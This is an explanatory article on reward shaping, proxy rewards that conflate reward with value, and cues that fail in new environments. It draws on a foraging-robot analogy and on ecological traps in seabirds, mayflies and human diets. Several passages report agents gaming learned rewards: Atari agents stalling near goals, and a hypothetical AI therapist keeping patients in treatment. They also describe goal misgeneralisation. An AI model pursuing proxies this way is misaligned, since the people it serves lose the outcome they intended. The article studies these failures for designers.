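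Leaving out γ can do more damage. Suppose the bonus is the new smell minus the old one. The robot can walk to the spilled perfume, collect 12 points and stay there. Because its trip never ends, it never loses those points, so it ends up with more than the 9 it would keep at the plums. With γ, the robot gets 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 points on arrival and then loses 0.12 for every step it stays. Over an endless stay, the discounted total of those losses is also 11.88, so the robot gains nothing from going to the perfume.

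Designers do use the simpler difference, which omits γ. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, a set of robot navigation benchmarks, the agent is rewarded at each step in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the goal, and penalized equally for moving the same distance away. It therefore gains nothing by circling. Omitting γ may matter little when episodes are short, but the theorem does not strictly cover this version.

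The designer still has to measure food when she uses this method. If the potential-based bonus is the only reward, every policy earns the same total, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. She has to reward the food itself, at least occasionally, and use smell to help the robot find it.

### Learning speed and early mistakes

The theorem compares policies by their total reward, but a learner still has to find the best one. Potential-based shaping gives it a head start. Suppose one Q-learning agent receives no bonus and has estimates Q(s, a), while another receives the bonus and has estimates Q(s, a) − Φ(s). After the same step, both make the same correction, because the potentials in the bonus cancel those in the estimates. An agent that starts from zero with the bonus therefore learns as if it had no bonus but had started with Φ as its guess at the value of each state. If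 the guess is poor, the agent first has to unlearn it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the guess matters, using the correct form of the bonus this time. They tested two potentials: the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and the negative of the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. They computed both from a full map, while the agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, for ten runs each.

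| Task and view | No bonus | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, agents without a bonus failed mainly because they could not find the opening. The shortest path leads through it, but the straight line often leads to the lava beside it. In the wall task, agents did well without a bonus, so adding one could improve little. The 0.65 in the last row averages seven runs that learned the task and three that never did. With so few runs, the difference between 0.65 and 0.94 was not statistically significant, but the straight-line potential did significantly worse there than no bonus.

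Those three failed runs got stuck in loops. When the potential is minus a distance, an agent that stands still receives a small reward on every step, because (γ − 1)Φ is then positive. In these runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (about 2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (about 2.1). A test of whether this caused the failures added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

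Shaping also made agents die more often early on. Falling into the lava ends the episode, and the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so an agent with a negative potential gets a bonus for falling in. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 and the best step forward about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonus adds up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned that. In the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53% of training episodes ended in the lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% with no bonus. In a simulation, these deaths only waste time, but a designer training a real robot near a hazard should check how much bonus the robot would get for stepping into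 it.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. That guarantee doesn't help if training ends before the agent finds the best policy. In one experiment in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety constraints, automated potential-based shaping led one algorithm to settle on a worse policy and another to settle on one that was as safe as possible but earned no reward. A different shaping method helped both algorithms. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

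### Treating means as ends

Giving the robot a small reward for being somewhere useful, without following the theorem, can lead to the worst possible result, even though a designer might expect little harm from a reward that draws the robot through the steps a person would take. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed an environment where this happens in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to.

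The environment has three states, described here in the forager's terms. The robot usually wanders in a valley (the "common state"), where its reward is 0. In a thorny thicket that smells of figs (the instrumental goal), the reward is −1 per step. Behind the thicket are the figs (the terminal goal), with a large reward M. In each state the robot can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the valley reaches the thicket with a small probability ε, and moving from the thicket always reaches the figs. The robot can stay in the valley or the thicket indefinitely, but from the figs it always returns to the valley. The designer wants the highest long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

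Take ε = 1/50 and M = 20. A robot that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the valley, then one in the thicket and one at the figs. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step, the highest possible rate.

Now the designer gives the robot a proxy reward that is correct except in the thicket, where it is 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, a robot that always moves earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step. Staying in the thicket earns 1 per step, so a robot that maximises the proxy goes there and never leaves. Its average true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

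Any proxy reward in the thicket above about 0.39, only 2% of the reward for the figs, has this effect. The share was far higher in the Hungry-Thirsty calculation because the agent there could eat several times per visit, whereas here each visit to the figs requires another long search.

Marklund and colleagues use the word *conflation* for a proxy that mixes up reward with value. The value V\* of a state is the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed the best long-run average, if the agent starts there and acts optimally. Only differences in value matter, so the valley's can be set to zero. A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with V\* if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

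c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

The constants c and k allow for rescaling or shifting the proxy, which changes no preference between policies. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value. The example gives these figures:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicket | −1 | 18.27 | 0.93 |
| Figs | 20 | 19.63 | 19.96 |

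The thicket has a high value because a robot there has finished the long search and is one step from the figs. With a tenth of the weight on value, the proxy still looks almost right, since it gives the figs nearly their full reward and the thicket less than 1. But the robot stays in the thicket because 0.93 is well above 0.39. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.07 is enough to keep it there.

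Their Theorem 1 generalises this result within the environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that much conflation has a true average of −1. The degree of conflation is fixed first, so the required M and ε can depend on it. For β = 0.1, the proof requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are sufficient but far from necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

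They also explain the result geometrically. Under each policy, the robot spends some fraction of its time in each state in the long run, and a point in a triangle can represent the three fractions. The corners represent spending all the time in the valley, in the thicket or at the figs. The policies the robot can follow fill a much smaller triangle inside this one, with the valley and thicket corners as its base and the always-move policy as its top. The smaller triangle is very flat because the robot can be at the figs at most once in 52 steps on average.

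A reward function is a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. When M is large, the true reward points almost straight up towards the figs, so the always-move policy is best. But the edge from that policy down to the thicket corner is nearly horizontal, so a proxy that tilts the direction slightly towards the thicket can push it past the perpendicular to that edge. The furthest point is then the thicket corner, and the robot switches from the best policy under the true reward directly to the worst, without passing through slightly worse ones.

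### Value learned as reward

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. In a common method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. It then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices.

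People also consider what will happen after a clip ends. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the person adds up the rewards in a clip and then adds the value of the state where it ends.

Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step. The starting state's reward cancels, so only the difference in value between the two final states affects the choice. The method has no term for value, so it fits the choices by assigning different rewards to the final states. By Theorem 2, the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1.

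The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the model exactly, that the data is unlimited, that every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or indirectly.

In the thicket example, a person who knows the true values would prefer stepping from the valley into the thicket over staying in the valley by a margin of 18.27. They would prefer stepping from the thicket to the figs over staying in the thicket by only 1.37, so they would choose that step about 80% of the time. The learned reward for the thicket is therefore nearly as high as for the figs, and the robot stays in the thicket. Theorem 3 shows that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above a certain bound. For ε = 1/50 the bound is about 1.02, so almost any reward that makes the trip worthwhile is large enough.

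Unlimited data is a strong assumption. With a margin of 18.27, the person would choose the valley only about once in 86 million comparisons, so real data could show that people prefer the thicket but not by how much. With longer clips, the method would recover a mixture of reward and value instead of the value alone. Still, more data cannot correct the error the theorem describes, because the method's model of how people choose is wrong.

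Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach the key it needs to finish the level. Marklund and colleagues recount that the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once, but it could stay on the ladder without limit. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward function may also have rewarded nearly catching him, which Marklund and colleagues count as a separate problem.

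### Where staying put pays

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average. A designer can check for both features. For example, even a small bonus for smell is risky if the robot can eat only rarely but can stand in a strong smell all day.

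One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and the intervals grow longer over time. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably give some credit for the short intervals. Cured patients leave, and the system gets no more reward from them, so a policy that maximises this reward might keep asking for short intervals and never cure anyone. A well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

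The paper proves Theorem 1 only for the three-state environment and leaves a general version to future work. It also describes its definition of conflation as probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari agents show that something similar can happen in a richer environment, though the only harm there was a lost game.

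### Paying for a change in value

In the three-state environment, the robot gets trapped if the designer uses the value function to reward it for being in a valuable state. If she instead uses the value function as a potential, adding the change in value at each step to the true reward, this trap disappears. The environment has no discounting (γ = 1).

| State and action | True reward | Expected change in value | Total |
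|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, move | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Valley, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicket, move | −1 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| Thicket, stay | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Figs, either action | 20 | −19.63 | 0.37 |

The robot receives 18.27 when it enters the thicket and nothing for staying there, and it loses all of it when it returns to the valley. The best action in each state now has an expected total of 0.37, which equals the best long-run average, and the other actions have less, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would still choose correctly.

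A designer rarely knows the true values, but she can use a rough guess based on a cue such as smell. If she adds the change in her guess to the true reward, errors in the guess can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. She loses this protection if she replaces the true reward with a learned estimate of the totals in the last column. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others on such rewards, which measure how good an action is compared with the best one available. The exact rewards preserve the best policies, but agents trained on approximations did poorly in a set of test environments.

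## Checking whether the cue will hold in another environment

Potential-based shaping limits the harm a bad cue can do while the robot is still learning from rewards for food. But designers often stop training a robot before they put it to use, so it uses whatever rule it has learned in fields it has never seen. If it learned to follow smell, it will do well only where smell still leads to food. Biologists study the same problem in animals, because people have quickly changed many of the environments in which animals' habits evolved.

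### Evolutionary traps

Animals use cues to decide where to live, what to eat and when to breed. After a sudden change in the environment, a cue that used to lead to good outcomes may stop doing so, and animals that still respond to it survive or reproduce less well. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an *evolutionary trap*. When the decision is about where to live, the trap is also an *ecological trap*. A bird is in an ecological trap if it nests in a hayfield because tall grass used to be safe, and then loses its chicks to a mower. A bird that swallows plastic because it resembles prey is in an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one.

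Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term "evolutionary trap" for the most severe cases, in which the cues that used to mark the best option now mark the worst, so animals may prefer the worst option. The spilled perfume would qualify, because it has the strongest smell in the field and no food.

A trap can arise because the cue appears without the benefit, as with the perfume. The benefit can also fall while the cue stays the same, as it would if a farmer sprayed the figs with an odourless poison. Both can change at once, for instance if a grower breeds a fig that smells stronger and contains less sugar.

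*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) presents a model in which ecological traps are more likely to drive a population extinct when they come from damage to existing habitat than when they come from the addition of a new, harmful habitat. One likely reason is that adding a harmful habitat leaves the old one intact. A forager that learns to avoid the perfume can still eat the figs, but if the figs themselves become poisonous, even a forager that chooses perfectly has less to eat.

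The reverse mistake is to avoid something good because it lacks the usual cue. Patten and Kelly described this in 2010 and called it a *perceptual trap*. Suppose a new shrub in the forager's field holds 9 units of food but has a smell of only 1. A forager that follows smell will walk past it every day. This mistake can be harder to correct than going to the perfume, because a forager that goes to the perfume discovers that there is no food there, but one that never visits the shrub has no chance to discover its food.

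### When following a cue pays

A cue can be wrong quite often and still be worth following. Suppose food is worth 10 to the forager, and eating something else that smells like food costs it 4. If a fraction *p* of the items with the smell are food, eating every such item earns an average of

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

per item. This is positive when *p* is greater than 4/14, or about 29%. In general, if food is worth *b* and a wrong item costs *c*, eating pays when *p* is greater than c/(b + c).

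The rule earns 8.6 per item when 90% of the items are food but loses 1.2 per item when 20% are, even though the forager's senses and rule are the same. The rule can also start to lose at 90% food if the payoffs change enough.

| Environment | Share that is food | Value of food | Cost of a wrong item | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10 | 4 | 8.6 |
| More wrong items | 20% | 10 | 4 | −1.2 |
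| Food loses its value | 90% | 0.4 | 4 | −0.04 |
| Wrong items become dangerous | 90% | 10 | 100 | −1.0 |

In the last row, the cue is as accurate as before, but the share of food would now have to be above 91% for the rule to be worth following. The designer therefore has to know how much harm each mistake does, as well as how well the cue correlates with food.

The threshold of 29% assumes that the forager's only alternative is to eat nothing. If it could earn 3 per item by digging for roots instead, following smell would be better only if more than half the smelly items were food. At 40%, it would earn 1.6 per item by following smell, so it would not starve, but it would earn less than by digging.

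A second check can protect a forager when its environment changes. Suppose the forager looks at each item before eating it, and so accepts 95% of the food but only 10% of the wrong items. When 20% of the smelly items are food, looking turns the loss of 1.2 into a gain of 1.58. In the original environment, however, looking lowers the average gain from 8.6 to 8.51, because the forager sometimes rejects good food. Natural selection might therefore never favour the second check there, which would leave the animal unprotected when its environment changed.

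### The evidence needed to call something a trap

An animal may live in a bad place because stronger rivals drove it out of the good ones or because it had nowhere else to go, so counting the animals in each habitat isn't enough to show which one they prefer. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps*, a 2006 review of the evidence, Robertson and Hutto wrote that to demonstrate a trap, researchers have to show that animals prefer the habitat where their fitness is lower, or like it as much as the other. They found convincing evidence in few of the published cases and concluded that traps were either rare or difficult to detect.

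A designer who suspects that her robot is following the wrong cue has to offer it a choice and weigh the food it gets from each option. If she only sees it standing beside the perfume, she can't rule out that it got lost.

### Seabirds and the smell of plastic

Many petrels, shearwaters and albatrosses (seabirds of the order Procellariiformes) find food on the open ocean partly by smell. Some respond to dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that reaches the air when krill and other small animals graze on floating algae. DMS seems to be a good cue in unpolluted water. In *Natural dimethyl sulfide gradients would lead marine predators to higher prey biomass*, Owen, Saeki and colleagues (2021) found that a predator would reach more prey by following DMS.

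Algae also grow on floating plastic. Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016), in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, tested whether such plastic smells of DMS. They left beads of three common plastics (high-density polyethylene, low-density polyethylene and polypropylene) in two bays for about three weeks. They found no DMS on 30 samples of new plastic, but every sample that had been in the sea carried some, between 0.6 and 28 micrograms per gram.

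They then combined 55 studies of 25 seabird species to see whether responding to DMS was linked to eating plastic. Their statistical model suggested that species that respond to DMS swallow plastic about five times as often as those that do not, according to a summary in the magazine *Bird Observer* by Larson, a science educator at the conservation organisation Mass Audubon. The university's press release, *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016), put the figure at nearly six.

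To include more species, Savoca and colleagues used nesting habits as a stand-in for the response to DMS, since species that nest in burrows tend to be the ones that respond. Across 62 species, burrow-nesters swallowed plastic about three times as often as surface-nesters.

Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds"*, accepted that plastic can pick up the smell of DMS and called this an important result, but they did not accept that it explains why seabirds eat plastic. They said Savoca and colleagues had counted three species as responding to DMS although experiments had shown that they do not. They also said the analysis included nine species that nobody had tested, counting three as responding and six as not responding. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues thought correcting these classifications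 would probably change the results.

They also objected to the use of nesting habits. Diving petrels nest in burrows but do not respond to DMS, and Savoca and colleagues had left them out for that reason. All but one of the surface-nesters in the analysis were albatrosses or fulmarine petrels. These birds differ from the burrow-nesters in many ways, including body size and diet. Albatrosses also have a different gut from petrels, which affects how long plastic stays inside them. A bird that keeps plastic in its stomach longer is more likely to have some when researchers examine it, even if it swallows no more than other birds.

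Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggested that birds mainly eat plastic because of how it looks. All petrels are selective about the colour of the plastic they swallow, whether or not they respond to DMS, and small fragments look more like crustaceans than like fish or squid. They also compared four species of prion, a kind of small petrel, from the same region and period. Among thin-billed prions, which neither filter their food from the water nor respond to DMS, 69% had plastic in their stomachs. The figure was 59% for Antarctic prions, the only prions that researchers have shown to respond to DMS, and only 30% for the species that specialises most in filter feeding. Plastic and krill also drift into the same places, so a bird that correctly follows a cue to krill will find plastic there too.

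Later comparisons give some support to the objection about relatedness. *Ecological drivers of marine debris ingestion in Procellariiform Seabirds* examined 1,734 dead birds of 51 species and found debris in 32% of them. Of the single factors it tested, a bird's species best predicted how many pieces it had swallowed. *Frequency of plastic occurrence varies across phylogeny but not ecology in seabirds* used 262 sources published between 1958 and 2024, and found that how often birds contained plastic varied with how their species are related, not with their ecology.

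Dell'Ariccia and colleagues say that three species, including the short-tailed shearwater, do not respond to DMS. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition* cites a 2010 survey that found plastic in every young short-tailed shearwater examined from the beaches of one Australian island. If Dell'Ariccia and colleagues are right about this species, birds can take in a lot of plastic without being attracted to its smell.

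Experiments with other animals have tested the smell more directly. Savoca, Tyson and others (2017) released water that smelled of plastic into tanks of anchovies. The fish gathered and changed their swimming much as they did for the smell of food when the plastic had been in the sea, but not when it was clean. Pfaller, Goforth and others (2020) blew scented air over 15 young loggerhead turtles. The turtles kept their nostrils above water longer when the air smelled of food or of plastic that had been in the sea than when it smelled of clean plastic or water. In both experiments the smell of plastic that had been in the sea made animals search for food, but neither measured how much plastic wild animals eat because of it.

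The disagreement may partly be about two stages of the same search. Savoca told National Geographic (2016) that DMS is "the dinner bell", which signals food in the area and makes birds less choosy about what they eat there. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also think that smell leads birds to an area, where vision and other senses take over. But *Anosmia impairs homing orientation but not foraging behaviour in free-ranging shearwaters* reports that shearwaters that had lost their sense of smell still fed successfully on short trips, perhaps because they remembered the way to feeding areas and then looked for other seabirds.

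Plastic from the sea clearly carries the cue, but the evidence that seabirds eat it for that reason is still weak. Neither the bead experiment nor the comparison of species shows that a bird prefers plastic to krill, which Robertson and Hutto would require. To fix the problem, Savoca and colleagues recommended plastics on which less algae would grow. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues replied that the chemicals for this can be toxic to other marine life and that putting less plastic into the sea would be better. Removing the smell might also do little good if birds choose plastic by sight.

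### Mayflies on asphalt

The evidence for a false cue is much stronger for mayflies. Their young live in water, and the adults live just long enough to mate and lay eggs. Near a mountain creek outside Budapest, six species regularly mated over a dry asphalt road and laid their eggs on it. Each female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none laid on the road survive. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, investigated what attracted the mayflies.

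They suspected polarised light. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and ordinary daylight contains a mixture of vibration directions. When it reflects off a smooth, level surface such as water, more of the vibrations are horizontal. The degree of polarisation measures how strongly one direction dominates, from 0% to 100%. Many water insects use horizontally polarised light to find water, and these mayflies turned out to do the same.

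Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road in the evening and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, they recorded 530 landings on shiny black plastic, ten on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. The table combines their measurements from several experiments, with brightness relative to the foil.

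| Surface | Brightness | Polarisation | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | Very strong |
| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% | Strong |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% | Slight |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | Almost none |

The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic but attracted almost no mayflies, so darkness alone cannot explain the result. Warmth cannot explain it either, because the sheets were the same temperature. The black plastic also stopped attracting mayflies when the researchers held it upright, which made the polarisation vertical. When they moved it slowly while keeping it level, the swarm followed it.

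The black plastic attracted all the mayflies swarming over the road within several tens of metres, although they had already mistaken the road for water. Within the range that Kriska and colleagues tested, stronger polarisation always attracted mayflies more strongly. Real water often gives a weaker signal because ripples scatter the reflected light in different directions, and light coming back up from under the surface is polarised vertically, which cancels part of the horizontal polarisation. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so no light returns from below to cancel the horizontal polarisation. Kriska and colleagues concluded that a road can be a *supernormal stimulus*, one that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object does.

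The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made this idea well known in the middle of the 20th century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that a thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks from chicks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Other experiments showed that an oystercatcher will try to sit on an egg far larger than any it could lay. A preference for "redder" or "larger" works well enough among natural bills and eggs, and nothing in the animals' past had led selection to put an upper limit on it.

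Supernormal stimuli are a natural example of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails outside its usual range. But a false cue can do harm even if it is no stronger than the real one. A road that looked exactly like the creek would still receive some of the eggs, all of which would die.

The choice experiments compared artificial surfaces with one another and with the road, so they do not directly show that mayflies prefer the road to the creek. The road also attracts mayflies because the sky above it is open, which they need for mating, and because the warmer air lets them swarm there for about 15 minutes longer. Still, the mayflies behaved the same way over the road and the creek, and Robertson and Hutto's definition of an ecological trap includes cases where animals like a fatal option as much as a good one. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent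 growth*, a study of midges, describes water insects that lay eggs on artificial surfaces as perhaps the most compelling examples of such traps.

These mayflies would save many of their eggs if they checked the surface again after landing. Some water insects leave an unsuitable surface after landing on it, but Kriska and colleagues never saw these mayflies do so. The researchers suggest that the visual signal may be strong enough to override the mayflies' other senses.

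The first traps of this kind were natural. In the Ice Age, tar pits in California and Ukraine caught large numbers of water insects, probably because the tar polarised light in the same way. But these pits were rare, so a female that followed polarised light would nearly always have found water.

### Ultra-processed food

People's taste for sweet and fatty food is the most familiar example of following a cue after the environment that made it useful has changed, but the best experiment on modern diets complicates this example. Hall, Ayuketah and others (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet, largely industrially made products such as packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat,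 fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they wanted.

People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained about 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost about as much on the unprocessed one. The diets offered contained similar amounts of sugar and fat, so the difference can't simply be due to extra sugar or fat in the ultra-processed meals. Participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against the simplest version of the supernormal-stimulus explanation, in which people overeat because the food tastes better than anything in nature.

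Researchers disagree about which property of the ultra-processed food made people eat more. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals had more calories per gram, because much of the fibre that balanced the two diets was in the drinks. People also ate these meals faster, so they may have taken in more before they felt full. Another theory is that people eat until they have had enough protein. Participants ate about the same amount of protein on both diets, and the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, which fits this theory but does not prove it. Fazzino, Courville and others (2023) reanalysed meals from this trial and another, and found that people ate more when meals were denser in calories, were eaten faster, or had more foods with combinations of fat, sugar, salt and starch thought to make food hard to resist.

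The trial is good evidence that this diet made people eat more over two weeks, but weaker evidence of an evolutionary trap in the strict sense, because it did not measure survival or reproduction. It also shows that a cue can be hard to identify even in a controlled experiment. A manufacturer trying to fix the problem would need to know whether to change the texture, the calories per gram or the protein, and removing sugar might achieve little.

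### How animals escape a trap

Animals can escape a trap by learning or by evolving. Schlaepfer and others discuss both in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (2005), which is about native species that encounter invasive ones.

Learning requires more than one chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one opportunity in its life to respond. A mayfly that lays all its eggs on a road, for example, has no second chance. An animal that does get several chances must also be able to connect the result with its choice. A forager that gets sick within minutes of eating a poisonous fig can learn to avoid figs, but it probably can't if the poison takes a month to act.

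Learning also depends on the past predicting the future. An animal using a win-stay/lose-switch strategy returns to a place where breeding went well and leaves one where it went badly. As that study's title implies, this strategy may fail when conditions change quickly, because last year's success may be a poor predictor of this year's.

Whether a trap forms and how long it lasts also depend on how animals acquire their preference, and *Trapped by habitat choice* distinguishes several mechanisms. Animals that choose a habitat by how well they actually perform in it should not fall into a trap, unless they misjudge their performance. A genetic preference changes slowly, so a trap can last a long time. The trap is less stable if animals prefer the habitat they grew up in, because some will end up in the better habitat by mistake. Their offspring will then prefer that habitat and leave more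 offspring of their own.

A population can evolve out of a trap only if some animals already behave differently and their descendants have enough time to become common. The number of such animals at the start affects how far the population falls. Suppose a population of 1,000 is caught in a trap. Animals that follow the cue leave an average of 0.6 offspring each, those that ignore it leave 1.2, and offspring behave as their parents did. If ten animals ignore the cue at the start, the population falls to about 60 after eight generations and then recovers. If only one does, it falls to about 11 before recovering. Schlaepfer and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a trap can cause extinction when a population drops below a critical size before it adapts. If that size were 50 here, only the population that started with ten such animals would survive.

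Rapid evolution may be one reason many species survive in landscapes that people have changed drastically, and there was considerable scope for it in the 2012 model of habitat change. Some traps are still much worse than others. In the model in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), where populations were spread over a network of habitats, traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitats, greatly reduced fitness and were very attractive.

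A robot can't learn to escape a trap once its designer has stopped training it, and if every copy runs the same policy, there is no variation among the copies either. The designer therefore has to find the traps before deploying the robots.

### Questions to ask about a training signal

The designer can start by asking what causes the correlation between the cue and the objective. Ripening makes a fig both sweeter and more fragrant, so smell should remain a useful cue wherever it comes from ripening fruit. She can then list everything else that would produce the same sensor reading, such as perfume, fruit-scented soap or an empty jam jar. The mayfly's cue depends on a surface being smooth, dark and level, whether or not it is wet. The cue worked because most such surfaces happened to be water, and it can stop working once someone builds a road with the same properties.

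DMS is more closely connected with food, since it enters the air when animals graze on algae. But it comes from the algae, not the krill, so it can appear wherever algae grow. A cue is safer when the objective itself produces it. If the robot could detect sugar directly, perfume would no longer fool it, but a jar of jam still might.

The second thing to estimate is how common false positives will be, which depends on how common food is as well as on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose the sensor detects a smell on 90% of food items and on 5% of everything else. In a field where half the items are food, about 95% of the items it picks out are food. In a field where only 2% are food, the figure falls to 27%, which is below the 29% at which eating is worthwhile. The smell and the sensor are the same, but food is scarcer, so most of the items the sensor picks out are not food. A designer who tests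 the robot in rich fields should recalculate this figure before sending it to poor ones.

She can also measure the share of smelly items that are food by examining a random sample of them in the new field. If 9 out of 20 are food, the estimate is 45%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 23% and 67%, so she can't yet be confident that it is above the 29% threshold. If 45 out of 100 are food, the range narrows to about 35% to 55%, so she can be confident that it is. When a wrong item does serious harm, the threshold is much closer to 100% and she needs a much larger sample. She should sample from the items the robot would choose, since those with the strongest smell may include more mistakes than the rest. She should also examine some items with no smell, to find out whether the robot is passing by food.

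Finally, she should ask whether the cue will take values outside the range on which she tested it. The strongest smell in training was 9, but the perfume has a smell of 12, so a robot that always goes to the strongest smell will go to the perfume. Even if only 5% of patches hold perfume, a robot that compares ten random patches will find perfume in at least one of them, and go there, about 40% of the time.

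She can record the highest reading seen in training and have the robot report anything above it instead of acting on it. Before sending the robot out, she can also look for places in the new environment where such readings are likely, such as near a soap factory. These checks would miss a false cue of ordinary strength, such as a poisoned fig with a smell of 9.

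## Testing whether the agent has learned the cue or the objective

Even if a designer chooses a reliable cue and rewards only the food, she may not know whether her robot has learned to pursue the food or the cue. If the strongest smell led to the most food in every training field, a robot that looks for food and a robot that follows smell would have gone to the same patches and earned the same reward. She can't tell from the scores which one she has, and more training in the same fields won't help.

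*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent in a maze that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching anything red would have given the same scores. If the agent later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might head for either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it can lead to goal misgeneralisation, though the proof does not establish how often that happens.

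Sometimes the training data shows which goal is the intended one, but training still doesn't select for it. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for light, and pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses both press as often as they can, and because training selects agents by their behavior, it doesn't favor either one.

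### How training settles a tie

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified learner that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts only how often it uses each. Suppose two of them, with weights w₁ and w₂, both earn the highest reward r\*, and the mixture as a whole currently averages r̄. If the weights follow the usual exponential (softmax) form and training steadily raises the average reward, then

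rate of change of ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r\* − r̄)

As long as worse policies keep r̄ below r\*, the policy that started with the larger weight increases its lead. If the robot can detect smell more easily than the look of a fig, the policy of following smell may start with the larger weight. Real training also changes the policies, so this is only a sketch of what may happen.

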